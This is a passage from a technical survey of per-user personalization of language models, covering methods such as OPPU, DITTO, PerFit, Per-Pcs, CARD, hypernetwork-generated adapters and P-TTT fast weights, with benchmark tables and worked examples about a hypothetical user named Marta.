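Supervised fine-tuning makes the person's own texts more probable. With n texts yᵢ, each written in response to a prompt xᵢ, the loss is

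L(Δ_u) = −Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δ_u)

For preference pairs, the developer can use the DPO loss from the first section but average it over one person's n pairs. The reference policy is the same model with the adapter switched off:

L(Δ_u) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(β hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the gap h from the previous section, computed for pair i with π(y | x; θ + Δ_u) as the trained policy and no context pairs in the prompt.

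The formula needs no term for the user, because every pair in the average comes from the same person.

### Why eight pairs are too few

Suppose Marta labeled eight pairs of responses and chose the shorter one each time. All the rejected responses also opened with a compliment, and all the chosen ones began with a verb. She may like short answers, dislike compliments or like instructions, and any of these preferences would explain all eight labels. But the first two predict different choices for a ninth pair in which the short response has a compliment and the long one doesn't. The loss covers only the first eight pairs, so minimizing it doesn't favor the right explanation.

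Many wrong explanations can fit a small set of choices. If 10,000 rules had nothing to do with Marta's taste and each had a 50% chance of matching her choice in any pair, each would have a 1/256 chance of matching all eight. About 39 rules would then be expected to fit her history perfectly. With 20 pairs, the expected number is about 0.01. An adapter doesn't work through a list of rules, but it has enough adjustable numbers to fit accidental patterns. In Llama 2 7B, a rank-8 adapter on two matrices in each of the 32 layers has about 4.2 million.

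The loss also keeps falling as the gap widens, even after the model has ordered all eight pairs correctly, and the constant β determines how soon this effect fades. For the model to give Marta's choice an implied probability of 95%, βh has to reach 2.94, which takes a gap of about 29 with β = 0.1 but only 6 with β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point. But β limits only how far the model moves, not in which direction, so it applies equally to a model that has learned to avoid compliments and one that has learned to be brief. Because Marta's eight labels never contradict one another, the loss has no minimum at any value of β, which is why early stopping matters.

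A low adapter rank lets training change each matrix only along a few directions, which probably favors changes that help with several pairs at once over memorizing each response. But even a rank-1 adapter on the same matrices has 524,288 numbers, or 65,536 for each of Marta's labels. Low rank and a high β reduce the damage from overfitting, but the missing information still has to come from more data about Marta or from other people.

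### One adapter per user, trained on the user's own texts

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) combines personalization through the prompt with separate weights for each user. Its method is called One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which covers techniques like LoRA that train only a small number of parameters.

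Tan and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B on seven LaMP tasks. For each task, they set aside the 100 or so users with the longest histories and first trained the model on everyone else's data to teach it the task, such as which 15 tags it could give a film. They merged the result into the model's weights, then trained a rank-8 adapter on each test user's history for two or three passes. When the history didn't match the task, they trained the adapter to continue the user's texts. In the tweet task, for example, the model has to write a paraphrase, but the history contains only finished tweets.

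An OPPU adapter starts from a model already trained on other users' data. It is also trained on far more than eight examples per user, with averages ranging from 56 tagged films to 960 product reviews.

The baselines started from models trained on the other users too. One put the four most relevant history items in the prompt, and another used a profile that a language model had written from the history. Word overlap (ROUGE-1) is on a 100-point scale:

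| Task | No personalization | Four retrieved items | Written profile | Adapter alone | Adapter and four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice, accuracy | 65.9% | 69.1% | 75.6% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| News category, accuracy | 78.7% | 83.2% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Film tag, accuracy | 47.8% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Product rating, average error in stars | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.321 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
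| News headline, word overlap | 18.6 | 19.8 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Scholarly title, word overlap | 47.6 | 49.9 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Tweet, word overlap | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 58.1 |

The adapter alone improved on the unpersonalized model in all seven tasks, but it outperformed prompting with four retrieved items in only two, ratings and scholarly titles. It did better than the written profile in four tasks and worse in three. The paper's main result, that OPPU beats all the baselines on all seven tasks, depends on combining the adapter with retrieved items or a profile. The best result for citations, 79.7%, came from combining an adapter, a profile and one retrieved item.

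Some of the differences also rest on few cases. The rating test has 112 reviews, so the errors of 0.223 and 0.179 total 25 and 20 stars. On citations, the adapter raised the number of correct answers from 81 to 84 out of 123. Tan and colleagues mark these gains as statistically significant, but a few different answers could reverse them.

An adapter should have an advantage over retrieval when nothing in the history resembles the new question. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 100 items in each history that were least similar to the question. On scholarly titles, retrieving one item scored 47.5, no better than the unpersonalized model, while an adapter trained on the same items scored 49.3. On tweets, the adapter fell to 52.8, almost the unpersonalized score, while retrieval still reached 54.3. These results suggest that an adapter can learn a user's habits from unrelated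 material for some kinds of text but not for all.

#### How much the shared first stage contributes

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PerFit*, include a baseline that skips OPPU's first stage and trains an adapter on the user's data alone, again with Llama 2 7B:

| Task | Other users' data only | This user's data only | Both (OPPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News category, accuracy | 78.7% | 59.1% | 81.0% |
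| Film tag, accuracy | 47.8% | 52.8% | 60.0% |
| Product rating, average error in stars | 0.223 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| News headline, word overlap | 18.6 | 12.0 | 19.1 |
| Scholarly title, word overlap | 47.6 | 48.9 | 51.9 |
| Tweet, word overlap | 52.7 | 39.8 | 53.9 |

In three of the six tasks, the adapter trained only on the user's data did much worse than a model trained without that user's data. It did better than that model on film tags, ratings and scholarly titles. Combining the two worked best on all six tasks. In the OPPU results, "per-user weights" therefore means a small personal correction to a model already trained for the task on data from hundreds or thousands of other people.

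The first stage helps partly because the version of Llama 2 in these tests had no training as an assistant. Without any fine-tuning, it scored only 3.0 on headlines. A current chat model can already write headlines, but starting from one doesn't guarantee good results. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, which starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OPPU raised accuracy on news categories from 65.3% to 78.1% but lowered word overlap on tweets from 37.6 to 35.3 and on long posts from 28.3 to 20.8. *CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that with Qwen3-8B, OPPU barely changed the scores for headlines (14.6 to 15.2), scholarly titles and tweets. Both papers propose competing methods, and OPPU may have been tuned less carefully than those methods. Even so, per-user fine-tuning doesn't work equally well with every model and task.

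A later section covers Salemi and Zamani's direct comparison of adapters with retrieval.

### Making preference pairs from a few texts

OPPU trains a user's weights to imitate what the user wrote, without examples of what the user would reject. DPO needs rejected responses, and most user histories don't contain any. Marta's sent mail shows how she writes to suppliers but includes no drafts she rejected.

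Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, get the rejected responses from the model itself. Their method, DITTO, assumes that a text the user wrote is better, for that user, than anything the model writes for the same prompt. Training goes like this:

1. Fine-tune an adapter briefly on the user's texts, or "demonstrations". This version also becomes the fixed reference policy.
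2. Have the current model write several responses to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Form preference pairs. In 70% of them, the user's text beats a response from the current model, and in 20% it beats a response from an earlier version. In the other 10%, a later version's response beats an earlier version's.
4. Update the adapter with the DPO loss and return to step 2.

If the model writes ten responses to each of seven prompts, one round gives 70 pairs with the user's text as the chosen response. The pairs reuse the same seven user texts, but they also show where the model's writing differs from the user's. If the model's responses keep opening with "I hope this message finds you well" and Marta's emails never do, DPO makes that opening less probable, while supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of what she did write.

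#### DITTO against prompting

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors, using seven training texts from each. Ten wrote emails and blog posts, and ten wrote news articles. The starting model was Mistral 7B Instruct. GPT-4 read a real text by an author and decided which of two generated texts was closer to it.

They also ran a user study with 16 people, whom they recruited on Twitter. Many were PhD students with experience in prompting. Each participant wrote two emails for each of two tasks, starting from a GPT-4 draft if they wished, so DITTO had four demonstrations per person. For two other email tasks, participants then made 20 blind comparisons between the outputs of the different methods. They could also write and refine a prompt of their own for GPT-4. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others:

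| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, user's texts in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | – | – | 46.9% |
| Mistral 7B, user's texts in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

DITTO's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with GPT-4 given examples on emails and blogs. The comparison with Mistral 7B is the best controlled, because the same model received the same seven texts either in its prompt or through training. Training outperformed prompting by 25 points on emails and blogs and by 42 on news.

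These results show that a few texts can be enough to train a useful adapter, at least for style. It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from matching the individual writer. Shaikh and colleagues found that GPT-4's emails used many more stock phrases than DITTO's, and most people might prefer an email without them. The study didn't include emails from another participant's adapter, which would have helped separate this general preference from the effect of personalization. The GPT-4 version also dates from 2023, and a current model might imitate examples in its prompt much better.

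The ablations support the earlier argument about overfitting. On emails and blogs, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 45.8% when Shaikh and colleagues updated the reference policy along with the model after each round, so that nothing tied the model to its starting point. Generating all the responses at the start, instead of fresh ones every round, reduced the win rate to 57.3%. More rounds helped at first, but performance declined after six. Most of the benefit came from the first few demonstrations. Compared with training on one text, training on three improved performance by 11.9%, and training on all seven improved it by 15.4%.

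Shaikh and colleagues also report that DITTO needs about a tenth as many examples from a person as training on that person's preference pairs. This makes sense, since a label on a pair gives at most one bit of information, while an email shows the person's greeting, length, tone and punctuation. But writing a demonstration takes longer than labeling a pair, and a user can prefer an answer that they couldn't have written. Marta, for example, may recognize a clear explanation of lease law without being able to write one.

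#### Choosing the rejected response

DITTO's assumption is reasonable for writing in the user's own voice, but a model's response isn't always worse. Training pushes the model away from rejected responses even when they would have suited the user just as well. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that training on inferred preferences can lower the DPO loss while making the responses worse for the user. It argues that without human-labeled pairs, whether DPO helps depends largely on how the developer constructs the pairs.

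One option is to look for responses that are clearly unlike the user. In *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025), the developer trains an adapter on the user's texts, samples several responses, and scores them with the adapted model's implicit reward. The lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one. This makes accidental rejection of a good response less likely, but the choice depends on what the adapter has learned about the user. If Marta dislikes compliments but the adapter has learned to penalize long answers instead, long answers will be rejected and further training will reinforce the mistake.

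### Fewer numbers to learn for each user

A developer can also reduce the number of weights that depend on the user. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, use only 20. All users answer the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, picking one of several responses each time. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire without anyone's choices and names 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humor. A small language model then scores each response from 1 to 5 on every feature. The only thing left to learn about a user is how much each feature counts:

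r_u(x, y) = Σ_f λ_f φ_f(x, y)

Here φ_f is the score on feature f, and λ_f is the user's weight for it. The probability of picking a response is a softmax over the rewards of all the responses on offer, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. Finding the weights is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

The developer then uses this reward to train a separate language model for the user. The model generates new responses, and the developer ranks them by reward and trains the model on the ranking with supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The developer can generate as many training examples as they want, but any mistake in the 20 weights affects all of them.

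FaST performed best overall in Thonet and colleagues' tests, but the tests suit it well. One dataset has eight simulated users, one for each combination of three either-or tastes (simple or expert, brief or detailed, friendly or impersonal), and GPT-4o labeled their choices. A short list of features describes such users almost perfectly. Marta's eight pairs are still too few for twenty weights, whereas this dataset has 50 training choices per user, which constrain the weights much better.

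#### Small shifts in the model's representations

PerFit, a method from Liu, Yu and colleagues, changes the model's hidden representations instead of its weight matrices. A hidden representation is the vector that the model computes for each token at each layer. In Llama 2 7B, this vector has 4,096 numbers.

Liu and colleagues measured how personal information changes these vectors by giving the model questions with and without the most relevant items from a user's history and averaging the difference for each user. In five of the six tasks, between one and four directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these differences, while the headline task required 34 directions. Most users' vectors moved in a common direction, with smaller differences between individual users. Random text of the same length caused a much smaller shift, so the effect wasn't just due to a longer prompt. However,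 the common shift may come more from having examples of the task in the prompt than from anything personal.

PerFit therefore trains in two stages. The first learns a change to the representations from all users, and the second starts from it and learns a smaller change for each user. Both have the form

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R picks out r directions in the hidden vector h, and the formula replaces the values of h along those directions with Wh + b, where W and b are learned during training. The rest of h stays the same. For film tagging, PerFit uses r = 4 in the personal stage and changes two layers, which takes about 65,500 parameters per user, compared with 4.2 million in OPPU's adapter.

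PerFit did about as well as OPPU or better, with far fewer parameters. It scored 63.0% on film tags, compared with 60.0% for OPPU, and 20.7 on headlines, compared with 19.1. The two tied on product ratings. PerFit scored lower only on tweets, with 52.5 to OPPU's 53.9.

Without the first stage, the small personal change still scored 80.1% on news categories and 19.0 on headlines, compared with 59.1% and 12.0 for the adapters trained only on the user's data. This fits the idea that training fewer parameters reduces overfitting, although the two methods also differ in their training settings and in which part of the model they change.

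#### A better starting point

The meta reward model of Cai and colleagues has only two personal weights. It is a preference predictor with two shared base scores, φ₁ and φ₂, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r_u(x, y) = w_{u,1} φ₁(x, y) + w_{u,2} φ₂(x, y)

Doubling both weights doesn't change which response scores higher, so a user's predicted rankings depend only on the direction of the weight vector.

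The "meta" part concerns where the weights start. For each training user, the procedure takes one gradient step from a common starting point w₀ on a few of that user's pairs:

w_u = w₀ − α ∇L(w₀; a few pairs from u)

It then tests the adjusted weights on the user's other pairs and changes w₀, φ₁ and φ₂ so that the same single step would have worked better. This is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), an established way to find a starting point that adapts quickly. It prepares weights that a few examples can adjust, whereas FSPO's meta-training teaches a model to read examples. Cai and colleagues also give extra weight to users whose preferences the model still predicts badly after the step, so that it doesn't serve only the majority.

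Training each user's weights independently, without the meta-learned start, lowered accuracy on PRISM for new users from 64.9% to 63.1%. That is below the 64.2% that a shared reward model reached for new users without personalization. So even a method with only two weights per user can do worse than a shared model if those weights start from poor values.

### Borrowing from other users' adapters

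If an earlier user had tastes like Marta's, a developer could reuse that person's adapter. Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024), in *Personalized Pieces*, tested this as a baseline. It scored 33.6% on film tagging, slightly below the unpersonalized model's 34.0%. Their method, Per-Pcs, builds a new adapter from parts of several people's adapters.

They first sort users with similar histories into 50 groups and pick the most active user in each group as a "sharer". They then train an adapter for each sharer the same way as in OPPU. A LoRA adapter has a separate pair of matrices for each place where it changes the model, and these pairs are the pieces. Another 50 or so training steps add a gate to each piece, a vector that indicates which hidden representations the piece suits.

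To assemble Marta's adapter, the system runs her history through the model. At each layer it compares the hidden representations with all the gates, selects the k pieces that match best, and adds them up:

ΔW = Σ_s w_s A_s B_s

The sum runs over the selected sharers, and a softmax turns their match scores into the weights w_s. The layer's output is then the input for the selection at the next layer. Marta's adapter requires no training, and the system stores only which pieces she uses and their weights, which takes one thirty-eighth of the storage OPPU needs.

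Per-Pcs beat OPPU or matched it, to within 0.2 points on word overlap, on five of six LaMP tasks. These tests used 100 randomly chosen users, not the most active ones. On film tagging, Per-Pcs raised the score from 34.0% to 41.0%, a little over half of OPPU's improvement to 46.3%.

Film tagging is also where OPPU gained the most in word overlap or accuracy, so it is the hardest test of whether borrowed pieces can replace personal training. On tweets, OPPU improved on the unpersonalized model by only 1.3 points, so there was little gain to lose. A mixture of 50 people's pieces can't represent a taste that none of them has, and the selection is based on what Marta's history is like, without testing whether the assembled adapter predicts her choices.

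#### An adapter for a group and a vector for a person

CARD, the method by Song and colleagues, trains one rank-16 adapter for each cluster of users with similar histories and learns a short vector for each individual. To learn what distinguishes Marta from her cluster, it pairs each of her texts with the cluster model's response to the same prompt and treats her text as the chosen one. Both texts are about the same thing, so they should differ mostly in style. DITTO uses the same kind of pairs to train an adapter for each user, whereas CARD uses them to adjust the model's output.

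At each token, the cluster model produces a list ℓ of scores for the possible next tokens. CARD adjusts it to

ℓ′ = ℓ + c · U(z ⊙ λ_u)

Here z is a compressed version of the model's hidden representation, λ_u is the user's vector of 128 numbers, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The matrix U turns the result into a correction for each token, and c sets the strength of that correction. All users share U and the matrix that produces z, so λ_u contains the only personal parameters.

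On the headline task, Qwen3-8B scored 14.6 without personalization. The cluster adapter alone raised this to 14.8, the correction alone to 20.7, and both together to 21.8. With only five items of history per user, the score was still about 21.6.

Song and colleagues conclude that the individual vector, λ_u, accounts for most of the gain, but their ablation also removes the shared matrices. Those matrices are trained on every user's pairs, and in every pair the human text is preferred to the model's. They could have learned to make headlines sound more like a journalist's in general, which would also explain why five items work almost as well as a full history. Giving each user someone else's λ_u would show how much of the gain comes from having the user's own vector.

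### A network that writes the adapter

The remaining option is to skip training for new users and generate their adapters with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* calls its version Profile-to-PEFT.

When a user asks a question, the base model's summary of the user's history is combined with the two past items most relevant to the question. An embedding model turns this text into one vector e. For each place m in the language model that needs an adapter, the hypernetwork G receives e along with a code for that place and outputs the two LoRA matrices:

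(A_m, B_m) = G(e, code for m)

During training, the system inserts the generated adapter into the frozen language model, measures how well the model predicts what the user wrote next, and adjusts G. Over many users, G learns which changes in the weights suit which kinds of profile. G can then produce an adapter for a new user in 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds of training for OPPU.

Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.0% accuracy on the LaMP classification tasks, compared with 56.8% for OPPU and 57.5% for a prompt with the user's full history. On writing tasks, its average word overlap was 32.2, compared with 30.1 for OPPU and 31.0 for the full-history prompt. For users unlike those in training, the full-history prompt did slightly better on writing, with 33.4 to Profile-to-PEFT's 32.6. OPPU was clearly better at predicting ratings in both tests.

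The ablations on those unfamiliar users give mixed evidence of how specific the adapters are to each user. Accuracy fell from 58.1% to 53.5% with a "shuffled" user profile, close to the unpersonalized model's 53.2%, but only to 57.0% with a "random" one. If "random" means the profile of another user, most of the improvement didn't depend on using the right user's profile. Accuracy fell by about two points with only the summary and by more than four with only the retrieved items, so the system depends heavily on the summary, which another model writes about the user.

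Like the "fast weights" in the first section, Profile-to-PEFT blurs the line between per-user weights and in-context personalization. The language model runs with different weights for different people, as in π(y | x; θ + Δ_u). But no training on Marta's data produces those weights. A shared network computes them from her history, just as a language model computes its response from a history in the prompt, and G's training on many users is a form of meta-training, as in FSPO. Because the retrieved items depend on the question, Marta even gets a different adapter for each question she asks. The formula is really

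π(y | x; θ + G(H_u, x))

where H_u is her history. If Marta deletes a preference from her record, the next adapter can reflect that immediately, whereas an OPPU adapter would need retraining. If the developer leaves out the retrieved items and uses only the summary, the system can compute one adapter for Marta, save it and load it like any other.

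## Testing whether the user's choices change the output

Several results in the last two sections could have come from something other than the user's own choices. Most of FSPO's lead over the base model may have come from preference training that required no information about the user, and CARD's headlines may have improved because of matrices that all users share. Accuracy and win rates can't show whether the model used a person's choices. To find out, a tester has to change the choices, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and check whether the output changes.

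Marta's focaccia pair shows that she bakes, contains two styles of writing, and has labels showing which style she chose. A tester can swap the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in all her pairs. The prompt still contains the same responses, but the labels now indicate a preference for compliments and long introductions. A model that still ranks the short wedding-cake answer first isn't using her labels.

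Cruder changes to the history are informative too, but they show less:

| Change to the history | What a change in the output shows |
|---|---|
| Remove it | The history matters somehow, perhaps only through its topics |
| Replace it with another user's | It matters whose history it is |
| Reverse the labels | It matters which responses the user chose |

### Simulated users with known tastes

Scoring the reversed-label test requires knowing which of two new answers a user with the reversed history would prefer. Nobody knows this for Marta's exact opposite, so researchers use simulated users, whose choices follow a known rule.

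Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built two such datasets from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model responses with separate scores for different qualities. In UF-P-2, one user always chooses the more helpful response and the other always chooses the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds a user who chooses by instruction following and one who chooses by truthfulness. The researchers dropped the pairs on which all users agree, so the two users in UF-P-2 disagree on every remaining pair, like A and B in the first section, and a shared model can't average more than 50%. In UF-P-4, three users can prefer the same response, so a shared model can do somewhat better.

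Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, simulated a more varied population. They collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts from strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and scored every response with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a random set of weights on those ten scores:

R_u(x, y) = Σ_b w_{u,b} RM_b(x, y)

These users often disagree. The most popular response won a majority of their votes on only about half the prompts, compared with close to 90% when the researchers simulated users by giving a reward model descriptions of people. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users closely resemble real people. The users differ only in how much weight they give each reward model, and some of the differences between reward models may be quirks that no person shares.

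### Reversing the labels

Wang and colleagues ran the test on preference predictors they had trained to read a user's pairs in the prompt. They set aside 100 pairs from each dataset as a pool of survey questions. Each test case contains four pairs from the pool, labeled according to the simulated user's rule, and a new pair for the model to rank.

Reversing labels at random would not be a fair test, since the new history might describe nobody, or somebody who agrees with the original user about the new pair. Wang and colleagues therefore try different sets of reversals, not always of all four labels, and keep a variant only if it meets these conditions:

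1. The original history clearly implies which response the user prefers in the new pair.
2. At least one simulated user would have made all the choices in the modified history.
3. Every user who fits the modified history prefers the other response in the new pair.

In UF-P-2, for example, reversing one of the four labels leaves three choices that match the helpfulness user and one that matches the honesty user. Neither user would make all four choices, so the variant doesn't count. Reversing all four labels turns one user's history into the other's, so that variant counts. With the four users of UF-P-4, reversing only some of the labels can also produce a valid history.

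The flip rate covers only cases that the model predicted correctly before the reversal and that have at least one valid variant. If C is the set of those cases and V_j is the set of valid variants of case j, then

flip rate = (1/|C|) Σ_{j∈C} (number of variants in V_j that change the prediction) / |V_j|

Suppose one case has four variants and another has only one, and the model switches its prediction for one variant in each. The flip rate is the average of 25% and 100%, or 62.5%, so each case counts equally, however many variants it has. A model that follows the labels perfectly would score 100%, and one that ignores them would score 0%.

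When the history was changed to describe someone with the opposite preference, the predictors that read the pairs in the prompt changed their predictions in 14.05% of cases. This flip rate is an average across three datasets and two models.

On UF-P-2, accuracy alone would have revealed the problem, because a model that ignores the labels scores about 50% there. The flip rate is more useful for data in which people mostly agree. If the majority view matches each user 85% of the time, a model can reach 85% accuracy without using any information about the user. The test would be stronger with a control, such as reordering the four pairs, because a model whose answers change at random whenever the prompt changes would have a high flip rate without following the labels.

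#### High training accuracy without learning the preference

The models did use the history in some way. On UF-P-2, adding the four pairs to the prompt raised training accuracy from 48.44% to 97.06% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 49.55% to 99.81% for Llama 3.2 1B. But accuracy on new prompts was only 53.33% and 51.88%, respectively.

Memorization could explain this gap. The four earlier questions differ from case to case, so they can identify the case. The model can learn that the first response is the answer for a certain pair when it follows those four questions. It can do this without using the labels, and what it learns doesn't help with a new pair. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the models rely on shortcuts such as a user's earlier questions.

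If so, part of the problem may be the training data. Showing the model the same pair with several different samples of the user's history would make the fingerprint less useful. Poddar and colleagues found this repetition essential when they trained their method on larger datasets, and FSPO also draws new context pairs each time it returns to a user.

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler fix. During both training and testing, they put an instruction before the examples that explained the labels and told the model to infer the user's likes and dislikes from them. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results were:

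| | UF-P-2 flip rate | UF-P-2 accuracy | UF-P-4 flip rate | UF-P-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the prompt | 6.83% | 53.33% | 20.82% | 60.46% |
| Pairs and instruction | 8.98% | 53.97% | 8.17% | 58.80% |

The instruction helped slightly on one dataset and hurt results on the other. In PrefEval, a one-sentence reminder greatly improved some chat models' answers. But those models were much larger, and the preference was stated plainly, such as a dislike of jazz, so they didn't have to infer it from labels.

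#### The same test on a user vector

The problem can also affect models that don't read the pairs as text. VPL, the method for which Poddar and colleagues built their datasets, turns a user's pairs into a vector z and gives it to a reward model. An encoder network outputs a mean μ and a variance for z, and training penalizes the encoder when these differ from those of a standard normal distribution. If the reward model doesn't need z, the encoder can most easily avoid the penalty by outputting the same μ and variance for everyone, which leaves a shared reward model with an unused input.

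In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether the encoder conveyed a user's choices by reversing all of the user's labels and looking at the vector instead of the prediction. On a simple dataset about favorite pets, the mean changed sign with Llama 3.2 3B, so that μ_swap ≈ −μ, while the variance stayed the same. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, neither changed, so the encoder had stopped conveying anything about the user's choices.

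Kim and Kim then used this test as a training objective. Their method, SPL, adds a loss that is lowest when reversing the labels reverses μ and leaves the direction of the log-variance vector unchanged. This encourages the encoder to record the user's choices, but the reward model still has to use that information.

VPL sometimes succeeds. Poddar and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels in users' histories to imitate careless answers. VPL still beat the alternatives with a quarter of the labels flipped. With half flipped, when the labels carry no information, its accuracy fell to that of a shared reward model. This drop is good evidence that their trained model used the labels, since otherwise flipping them would have made no difference. VPL scored 74.75% on UF-P-2 with GPT-2 in their experiments, but about 50% when Wang and colleagues trained it on other models. A successful test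 of one model therefore doesn't guarantee that another trained with the same method will use the labels.

### P-TTT writes the choices into fast weights

Wang and colleagues propose preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), in which the labels directly determine how the model changes. Each layer of a transformer ends with a small network whose last step multiplies a vector of activations k by a matrix W. In every sixth layer, P-TTT treats W as fast weights and updates it from the user's pairs before the model scores anything new.

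For each past pair, the model takes k at the last token of the chosen response, k⁺, and at the last token of the rejected one, k⁻. It then applies

W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vector v comes from the part of the reward model that turns its final representation into a score, so moving the layer's output along v should raise the score. The constant η sets the size of the update and is 0.5 in the experiments. After the update, a new response scores higher if its activations resemble those of responses the user chose, and lower if they resemble those of rejected ones.

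The update is one step of gradient descent on the loss

L(W) = vᵀWk⁻ − vᵀWk⁺

This loss is linear in W, so its gradient is the same whatever W currently is, and the model can compute the update without the backward pass that ordinary training needs. After m pairs, the total change in one layer is

W_u − W₀ = ηv Σᵢ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻)ᵀ

Each user's change to the weights is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which is the product AB of a rank-1 adapter. The column ηv is the same for every user, and the row sums the differences between the responses the user chose and those they rejected. As in FSPO, meta-training across many users adjusts the shared weights so that these changes work well.

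The fast weights hold nearly all the useful information in the history. When Wang and colleagues also kept the pairs in the prompt, accuracy changed by less than half a point on each dataset.

#### An example with two dimensions

Suppose k has only two entries, one for brevity and one for compliments. (Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, and few have such a clear meaning.) Let v and the vector that produces the score both be (1, 0)ᵀ, so the score is the first entry of the layer's output.

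In the focaccia pair, say, the response Marta chose has k⁺ = (0.9, 0.1)ᵀ and the one she rejected has k⁻ = (0.2, 0.8)ᵀ. The difference is (0.7, −0.7)ᵀ, and with η = 0.5 the update adds this matrix to W:

| | Brevity | Compliments |
|---|---|---|
| First output (the score) | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Second output | 0 | 0 |

Now the model scores two answers about the wedding cake. The short, plain one has activations (0.8, 0.2)ᵀ, so its score changes by 0.35 × 0.8 − 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.21. The long, flattering one has (0.3, 0.9)ᵀ, and its score changes by −0.21. Together, these changes favor the short answer by 0.42 points. If the shared weights alone put the flattering answer ahead by 0.30, the short one now leads by 0.12.

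Reversing the labels makes the difference (−0.7, 0.7)ᵀ and changes the sign of every entry in the matrix. The gap moves 0.42 points the other way, so the flattering answer leads by 0.72 and the prediction flips. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any model with one such layer, reversing all the labels turns a change in the gap into an equal and opposite one.

Reversing the user's labels doesn't have to flip the prediction. If the shared weights had favored the short answer by 0.60, that answer would lead by 1.02 with Marta's labels and still by 0.18 with the reversed ones. The proof also doesn't cover the full model, which has several layers with fast weights. In the experiments, P-TTT's average flip rate was 77.81%.

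A second pair can help show whether Marta's first choice was about length or compliments. Suppose she also chose a response with activations (0.6, 0.2)ᵀ over one with (0.5, 0.9)ᵀ. These differ little in length but a lot in compliments, and the sum of the two pairs' differences is (0.8, −1.4)ᵀ. Now compare a short answer with a compliment, (0.8, 0.8)ᵀ, and a long one with hardly any, (0.2, 0.1)ᵀ. After the first pair alone, the update favors the long answer by only 0.035. After both pairs, the update favors the long answer by 0.25, because it now gives more weight to Marta's dislike of compliments than to her taste for brevity.

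### Accuracy of P-TTT and eight other methods

Wang and colleagues compared P-TTT with eight other predictors, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B as the base models. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | UF-P-2, Qwen | UF-P-4, Qwen | PersonalLLM, Qwen | UF-P-2, Llama | UF-P-4, Llama | PersonalLLM, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 58.5 | 50.0 |
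| Pairs in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| PLUS, a learned summary | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 58.7 | 50.8 |
| GPO | 50.5 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 56.6 | 50.1 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| SPL | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 59.2 | 50.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 70.7 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| In-Place TTT, fast weights updated to predict text | 50.3 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 49.5 |
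| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |

P-TTT scored highest in all six columns, beating the next best method by an average of 3.9 points. GPO, the small predictor that works from the language model's vectors, was close to chance on UF-P-2 and PersonalLLM, and did worse than the shared reward model on UF-P-4.

Meta Reward Modeling, the method by Cai and colleagues that starts from meta-learned weights and adjusts a few for each user, came second in four columns where most other methods were near chance. On UF-P-2, it beat the in-context model, which reads the user's pairs in the prompt, by 16 to 19 points. On PersonalLLM, it led by seven points with Qwen but only 1.4 with Llama, where the in-context model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across runs. On UF-P-4, it was one point behind with Qwen and two points ahead with Llama.

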